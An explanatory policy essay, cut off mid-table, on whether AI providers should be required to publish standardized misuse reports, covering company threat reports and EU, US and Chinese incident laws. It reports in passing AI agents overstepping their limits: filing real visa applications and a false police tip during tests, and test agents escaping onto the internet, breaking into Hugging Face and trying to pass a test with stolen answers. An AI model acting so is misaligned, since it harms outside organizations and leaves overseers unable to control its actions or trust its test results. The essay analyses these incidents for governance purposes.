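# Should AI Model Providers Be Legally Required to Publish Standardized Misuse Reports?

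## What AI companies' misuse reports contain and how they differ

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, employ investigators to look for customers who use their AI models for fraud, hacking or covert propaganda, and to close those customers' accounts. Both companies publish reports on some of what the investigators find. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish related material. The companies write these reports voluntarily, and each decides what to include.

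Legislators are being asked to decide whether every major provider should have to publish such reports in a standard form. A provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others, directly or through other firms. The proposal has three parts. Companies would have to report by law, they would use the same categories and definitions so that readers could compare their figures, and they would make the reports public. Legislators could adopt some of these parts without the others. For example, they could require standardized reports that only a regulator sees, or require companies to publish reports but let each choose its own format.

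### What counts as a misuse report

Misuse means a person or group using a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose. A misuse report is a recurring public document in which a provider describes the misuse it has found and how it responded. An incident report covers a single event. The company usually has to send it to a regulator by a deadline, and it often stays confidential. Providers may also warn the police about a user who seems likely to hurt somebody. Such a warning identifies a person and has to arrive quickly, and it does not inform the public.

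Since autumn 2026, misuse has been easiest to confuse with control incidents, in which an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools as well as answer questions) breaks its operator's limits without being told to. That October, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes a control incident as involving "significant uninstructed actions", and counts an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. In a footnote, the agencies class an agent's actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection, where an attacker plants commands in text that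 the agent will read. Such actions therefore do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

Hoefer (2026) gives an example of a control incident in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. In another test, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. The tip would have been misuse, rather than a control incident, if a prankster had told Claude to send it.

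Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that set up AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until they no longer detected it. The agents worked with little supervision, but they did what the group wanted, so a reporting law limited to control incidents would not cover this case.

### Who publishes, and how often

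OpenAI began publishing misuse reports in February 2024. Its early reports were collections that came out every few months. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had ten case studies, ranging from fake job applicants to Chinese hacking groups. In the October edition, OpenAI put the running total at over 40 networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, was another collection, with seven named cases. Since then, the company has also published shorter reports on a single theme. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covered two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Others followed in August and October.

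Anthropic's reports are longer and less frequent. It issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025, then no more in the main series until September 2026. The September 2026 report is more than 140 pages long and describes activity from December 2025 to August 2026. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and "distillation", which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

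The other large firms' publications are harder to compare with these. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a survey of how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used its Gemini model. A second report that November gave more space to malware. Microsoft described five state-linked groups in February 2024, after a joint investigation with OpenAI, which published its first report the same day. Microsoft also reports as a security vendor on attacks against its customers and others, whichever tools the attackers used. In July 2026 it described a method of stealing data from hotel guests over WiFi, and Anthropic later wrote that the Russian group using Claude had stolen data the same way. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Reports*, including one for the first quarter of 2025, mostly concern networks of fake accounts on Facebook and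 Instagram. They contain little about misuse of Meta's Llama models, which people can download and run on their own machines without Meta seeing how they use them.

The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reviewed thirty AI companies in the United States and China for *The AI Threat Transparency Gap*, which gives a rough count for the wider industry. It found that 60% of the US firms and none of the Chinese ones had detailed, publicly available information on "novel risks involving their products, services, or consumers". Novel risks are a wider category than misuse. A company that wrote only about its model's own failures could presumably be counted, so the share of these US firms with true misuse reports is probably below 60%. The think tank released the findings in December 2025 as *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), through AI Imperative 2030,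 a project that campaigns for a US-led "open world" to win the AI race. The result suits that campaign, though this does not mean the count is wrong.

American companies' reports cannot fill the gap left by the lack of reports from Chinese companies. In October 2025 OpenAI described users of Chinese-language accounts who used ChatGPT for help with phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords) and asked it how they might automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. If they did, only DeepSeek or whoever hosted the model could have seen it.

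### One case from detection to publication

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) is a good example of a misuse report. The investigation started from AI-generated social media posts. People writing to ChatGPT in Russian had asked it to produce comments, mostly in English, and to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and much of the material promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel.

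OpenAI's investigators then examined the institute's website, whose articles had not come from OpenAI's models. The site dated from February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its supposed experts, and carried a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles credited to the experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration policy, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Another text referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname. OpenAI took this as a sign of machine translation from a Slavic language.

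OpenAI banned the accounts and published a report on the case. It judged that the operation had a small audience. Typical posts drew few views, though the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

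Readers can check much of this because the report includes screenshots, channel names and links to the original articles, which let anyone repeat the comparison that exposed the copying. They have to trust OpenAI about what happened inside ChatGPT. OpenAI does not say how many accounts it banned, when it banned them, how long they had been active or what first drew attention to the posts. (Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists that company's usual sources of leads as detection tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public material.) OpenAI considers a Russian origin "very likely", citing the language and the VPNs as evidence. It could not determine the relationship between the operators and a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences. It also does not mention alerting Telegram, X or the other platforms. The ban removed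 a tool for writing posts, but the website could continue because it never depended on ChatGPT.

### How companies choose cases and what they count

Anthropic says its cases are not typical misuse but "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has identified. The PDF edition of its report gives about 40 pages to influence operations, nearly as many to hacking, and four to scams and fraud, but those proportions don't show how often each kind of misuse occurs. OpenAI's reports are also collections of case studies, but the company draws trends from them, for instance that attackers add AI to existing routines more than they build new ones around it. That may well be right, but it is a generalization from cases that OpenAI picked, which adds to the criticism that the reports are public relations.

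Companies publish few totals, and those they publish are hard to compare. OpenAI's figure of over 40 networks by October 2025 covers every kind of misuse it had reported. A year later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the company counted 30 covert influence operations exposed in two and a half years. That count is only part of a new total that was not stated, so readers cannot tell from the two figures whether misuse rose or fell. Cases also vary in size. One in the February 2026 report is based on a single account, and another on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts plus a business customer that had built the model into its own chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams, but its summary gives the ratio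 without the underlying counts.

Anthropic publishes totals on a separate page of enforcement statistics. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. For the second half of 2025, No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a website that collects such disclosures, lists 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Bans therefore fell by more than a third and then more than doubled, which could reflect changes in the number of bad actors or in how Anthropic detects them. The totals also include bans for reasons other than misuse, since an account can lose access for breaking the terms of service or for connecting from an unsupported country.

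Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The analysis covers a stated period and population and gives a percentage, which is roughly what a standardized report would need. However, the 832 accounts are equal to fewer than one in 2,000 of the 2.14 million that Anthropic banned during 2025. Anthropic also has experience with fixed forms, since its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies templates that EU rules prescribe.

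### Names and technical indicators

OpenAI gives many of its cases nicknames, such as "Date Bait" for a romance scam and "Fish Food" for a Russian content farm. Anthropic numbers its attackers and calls the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". Security firms also have their own labels. One set of phishing accounts in OpenAI's October 2025 report overlapped with a group that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388.

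Both companies cautiously try to connect their names for attackers to those used by others. Anthropic describes its attribution of GTG-20006 as consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. OpenAI found Korean-language accounts whose habits matched those of North Korean hackers but declined to attribute them on its own evidence. These names matter because attackers move between providers. OpenAI discovered that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was run by an actor OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier under the name "A2Z", and it credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the match.

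Such matches are easier with technical indicators, which are details such as web addresses, file fingerprints or account names that let defenders recognize the same attacker again. Anthropic includes "indicators of compromise" with the GTG-20006 case and names the group's malware. In two malware cases from October 2025, OpenAI shared indicators with partners but did not include them in the case studies. The reports mostly leave victims unnamed. Anthropic reports, for example, that criminals reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at "an airline", which passengers have no way of identifying.

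### How companies judge impact

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked different questions about hacking. In October 2025 OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers abilities they could not have found elsewhere, and saw no evidence that they had. In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. It concluded that lone operators now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Models improved a great deal between the two reports, which explains some of the difference. But the answers could have differed even in the same month, because a model can help a gang rob many more people without teaching it anything new.

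Much of the evidence in fraud cases comes from the fraudsters. In the "Date Bait" case of February 2026, a network that probably operated from Cambodia lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service and pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI first describes the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". It is more cautious in the impact section, where it reports that the scammers' own messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but that it could not verify either claim.

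OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which it published on 8 October 2026, describes two cases. The first was a Russian campaign in Latin America, aimed mainly at Ukraine's reputation and partly at politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its operators ran a fake research body, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to produce forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. According to Bot Mutiny, though, most of the activity on ChatGPT was writing reports to a superior. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, its highest rating so far and its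 first at that level, but warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The second case was an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles from the operation between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four. It rated a parallel effort to post social media comments, which few people noticed, Category Two. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but Bot Mutiny notes that reporters at the US broadcaster NPR identified outlets including the Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos.

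### What companies do about it

Every case study from the two companies involves a ban or some other disruption. Anthropic also says, in general terms, that it strengthened its safeguards after each case and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". OpenAI told the relevant authorities about both October 2026 cases. Neither company routinely reports what the authorities did next, or whether the people behind the accounts came back. Some of them do come back, and OpenAI's June and October 2025 reports each have a chapter on "recidivist" influence activity.

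OpenAI's February 2026 report gives an unusually full account of what can follow a refusal. It describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports on what those reports called "cyber special operations". The operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and some of the work used Chinese AI models installed on the operators' own machines. The status reports suggested that the campaign against the prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

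## What existing laws require companies to report, and to whom

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires companies to publish regular reports on how people misuse their models, but several require companies to report particular events to a government body. European and American lawmakers wrote their rules mostly for severe harm and dangerous malfunctions, so the rules don't cover the typical case in a voluntary misuse report. China's rules cover ordinary misuse, but companies report it only to the authorities.

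### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the European Commission's guide to complying with these duties, was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them.

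actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the central duty, in Article 55. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. In some cases they must also tell national authorities.

An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

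- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning", so deliberate misuse can apparently qualify if it has one of these results. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticized.

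The *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary Code of Practice specifies how many days "without undue delay" means. A company that signs has two days from learning that its model was involved to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

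This is more than OpenAI or Anthropic usually publishes about a misuse case, but the public has no right to see it because Article 55 places everything providers submit under the Act's confidentiality rules. Under the Code, companies should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model assessments where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they are not asked to publish summaries of incidents.

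Companies that break the Act's reporting rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Article 101 sets the same maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Meta declined to sign the Code that month, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Like any provider that doesn't sign, Meta must still show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55. xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules.

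A year later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. These requirements now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report serious incidents to the AI Office, which will pass the information on to a national authority.

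One part of the Omnibus addresses misuse by banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the preamble, providers of other systems should correct this kind of misuse when they observe it or hear of it, but they don't have to publish anything about it.

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

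### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. All three require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the three laws define the term identically.

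The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm. One covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and another covers loss of control over a model, but both apply only if this leads to death or injury. A third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the laws use only for events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

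California gives companies 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. New York is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois also has companies report to the state.

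California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The public will learn little from these reports. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than the date of the event and a short summary. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the definition is so narrow, that report could be nearly empty. Large developers must separately publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but those documents describe a company's plans and tests rather than what its customers did.

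Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to let companies comply through federal or European rules instead. The advocacy group Encode was among the bill's sponsors, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

New York's bill met similar resistance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law, and they passed those changes in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favor of the bill while asking for a single federal law. Some investors and executives were more hostile. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already chosen the bill's sponsor, congressional candidate Alex Bores, as its first target.

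### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its internal tests had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, so this was an accident rather than misuse. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI was legally required to report the incident.

Arnold and Llerena think the state laws arguably did not require a report. The break-in caused no injuries and nothing like $1 billion in damage, so only the category on deceiving the developer could apply. They go through it element by element:

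- **Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. They may have been deceiving OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available, and public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behavior.** This was arguably satisfied. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
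- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest to satisfy, because the actual damage was so far from the mass harm that the laws describe.

California officials reached the same conclusion. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, they said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful. They say the break-in arguably had none of the results listed in the Act, since it did not hurt anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents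 include cybersecurity breaches. The Code also gives a deadline for cyberattacks, but it is voluntary and can't widen the legal definition. OpenAI's notification doesn't prove that the law required it, because a company can report more than it has to.

OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that the company had not filed formal reports on two other episodes. In one, outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had looked for security flaws in RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. In the other, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

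Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside organizations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient before it sent formal requests. In late November, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office had asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

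It isn't clear how far the investigation can go. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption prevents it from covering testing, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts who question the extent of the EU's powers. The objection about testing matters less for misuse, since most misuse involves products that companies have already released.

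### The US federal government

The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents or misuse. Merken and Scarcella list the narrower duties that could apply. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products, but this power does not require companies to report.

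One older federal law covers a type of misuse by requiring online services that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These reports are about individual cases, and the public does not see them.

In October 2026 the White House began to demand more. The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said in a 9 October statement, published in full by Axios, that reporting was "not optional". According to Hoefer, the task force demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. A few days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

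The statement specified no consequence for companies that did not report. No statute backs the demand, so compliance seems to depend on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the administration. On 12 November the task force also advised agencies to encourage reports by limiting companies' liability.

Congress has considered firmer rules. One bill would require companies to report dangerous model behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. As Merken and Scarcella describe them, neither would require public reports of misuse by customers.

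In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the state reporting rules may not last.

### China's duty to report illegal use

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, requires providers to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities when they find it. If a provider finds illegal content, it must also promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. If it finds a customer using the service for illegal activities, it must also keep records and warn the customer or restrict, suspend or end the service.

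This comes closer to a duty to report misuse than anything in the European or American laws, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. However, Article 14 sets no deadline for the report, does not require a public version, and leaves the definition of "illegal" to Chinese law, which also forbids much political speech. A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws or, where those have no relevant provision, a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. The authorities can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious.

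China has since added faster deadlines for cybersecurity incidents. Under rules in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a relatively major incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These rules mainly concern harm to networks and data, so they add little to what companies must report about customers who use a chatbot for fraud or propaganda.

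### One propaganda case under every law

Suppose a group linked to a foreign government uses a chatbot to write articles and comments for fake local news sites, much as in OpenAI's October 2026 cases. The provider finds and bans the accounts. Many people have read the articles, but nobody has been physically hurt.

| Law | Is a report due? | Who would receive it? | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
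| EU AI Act | Probably not, unless the campaign led to a breach of fundamental rights law | AI Office | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Nobody | No |
| US federal government | No statute requires one, though the task force might expect it | Federal officials | Not as of right |
| China | Yes, if the use is illegal under Chinese law | Chinese authorities | No |

In the EU, only the fundamental rights part of the definition could apply. The argument that it does would be strongest if the group had misused real people's personal data or tried to keep some citizens from voting, and much weaker for misleading articles about foreign policy. If the incident qualified, a company following the Code would have 15 days to report it.

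The Code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess, so the campaign could affect what a provider tells the AI Office about its model. The public might eventually read a general summary of that risk without learning that the campaign happened. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires many online services to publish figures on how they moderate content and restrict accounts. Those figures might include the banned accounts but would not show who was behind them or what they wrote.

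The case fits none of the four categories in the state laws. Nobody stole the model or lost control of it, there was no mass harm, and the model deceived readers on its customers' behalf, not its developer. Much more damaging misuse would probably not qualify either. In the airline case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but a data theft without injuries would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage before these laws could apply.

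The federal reporting rules on investors and leaked data would not normally apply, because the provider's own systems have not been breached. The task force's demand covers incidents involving developers' models, which could include propaganda, although the task force made it after accidents with AI agents. OpenAI still chose to tell both the relevant authorities and the public about its October cases.

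In China, whether a provider would report a group depends on whom the group works for. A provider that found a foreign government's agents spreading propaganda against Beijing would clearly have to stop them and report it. It is hard to imagine the same provider reporting a campaign that Chinese officials had ordered against people abroad. The provider might not know about such a campaign, because operators can run models on their own machines, where no provider monitors their use. The operators in OpenAI's February 2026 case ran some Chinese models this way.

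## The case for a mandate: selective disclosure and comparable figures

The argument for requiring misuse reports by law rests on four claims:

1. Companies choose which cases they publish, so voluntary reports give a skewed picture.
2. Companies that publish nothing will only start if the law makes them.
3. A common form would let readers compare companies.
4. Companies will do more about misuse once the public can compare their figures.

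The claim that voluntary reports are selective has the strongest evidence, and the claim that published figures would change what companies do has the weakest.

### Selective reports and the charge of marketing

Companies admit that they select the cases they publish, and some critics say they do so to advertise. This criticism was loudest after Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organizations, and that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the intrusion work by itself.

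Anthropic's report contained no technical indicators, so defenders could not use it to look for the same attackers on their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it held no actionable intelligence and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who called it "90% Flex 10% Value" and a security specialist known as djnn, who found none of the details that threat reports normally include. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators in its own report on a group it believed was using AI.

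Other critics attacked Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta released open models, so it also had a stake in the matter.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That answers part of the criticism, but defenders without such an agreement still had nothing to search for, and outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had to step in, where the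 model made things up, and which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well.

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, accepts that AI companies' misuse reports are partly marketing, meant to win the trust of business customers. But it argues that dismissing them is a mistake, because only the model providers can see this activity and because security companies seldom reveal attacks on themselves until they have to. A company that is ridiculed for publishing and ignored when it stays silent has a reason to stay silent. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that as long as incident reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose more will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. This supports a mandate, because if every company had to report, none would look worse merely for doing so.

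A mandate would not end selective reporting if companies could still decide what was important enough to include. Under US securities law, listed companies must announce significant events on a public form called the 8-K, but for many types of event they judge for themselves whether investors would care. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,856 AI-related filings from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all of them concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and hardly any concerned risks. A misuse law would therefore need to define which cases companies must report, such as every network above a certain number of accounts.

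### Companies that publish nothing

California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers was necessary. They acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found some developers' reporting inconsistent or insufficient. The finding is about plans for managing catastrophic risk, but the same reasoning could apply to misuse reports if some companies will not publish them voluntarily.

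Some companies seem to be in this position. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Seven were about monitoring after release, including whether the company discloses misuse incidents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on these seven, while IBM scored seven, OpenAI five and Anthropic four.

Cooperation with the index has also fallen. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports on their own practices. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted did so, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, but the scores are not fully comparable because more than half the questions were new and some of the old ones had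 become stricter.

Outsiders cannot easily find out what companies don't disclose. The Federation of American Scientists notes that public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news stories, which probably cover a small fraction of what happens. Companies also seem to tell each other little. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw. Flaws differ from misuse, but competition discourages companies from sharing information about either.

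OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* credited Anthropic with one comprehensive misuse report. Anthropic has published three more since then, and the latest includes indicators for its main Russian case. Voluntary reporting has therefore improved at the companies that already do it. A law would mostly affect what those companies include and whether they could stop reporting.

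Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary systems have limits even when many organizations take part. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. In cybersecurity, the federal government has moved from voluntary standards toward mandatory reporting in selected areas.

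A law would also fail to cover misuse of models that people run on their own machines. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept this limit. They expect most people to use open models through cloud services, and propose that those services report instead.

### Two companies with the same amount of misuse

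A common form would make reports easier to compare, but the comparison could mislead. Suppose two companies each have a million accounts, of which 10,000 are malicious. Company A finds and bans 6,000 of them, while Company B finds and bans only 1,000. A reader who sees only the bans would probably conclude that Company A has six times as much misuse. But both companies started with the same amount, and Company B still has more than twice as many malicious accounts left.

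A provider cannot count misuse it doesn't detect, so its ban total depends both on how much misuse there is and on how well the provider looks for it.

User numbers would help readers compare companies of different sizes, but they are hard to get. Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. User numbers would not help in this example, though, because Company A would still report 6,000 bans per million accounts and Company B 1,000.

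Information about detection would help more. Companies could report which products they monitor, how they do it, and how many cases they found themselves rather than through outside tips. If most of a company's cases came from outsiders, its own monitoring would probably be missing a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, not misuse, so the share could be quite different for fraud or propaganda. The paper also compares the published safety frameworks of 11 developers, which varied substantially in how much they disclosed about monitoring.

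The most useful addition would be an audit sample. After the bans, an auditor would pick accounts at random from those still open and examine them closely. With 10,000 accounts from each company, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Found and banned | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious accounts in the sample | About 40 | About 90 |
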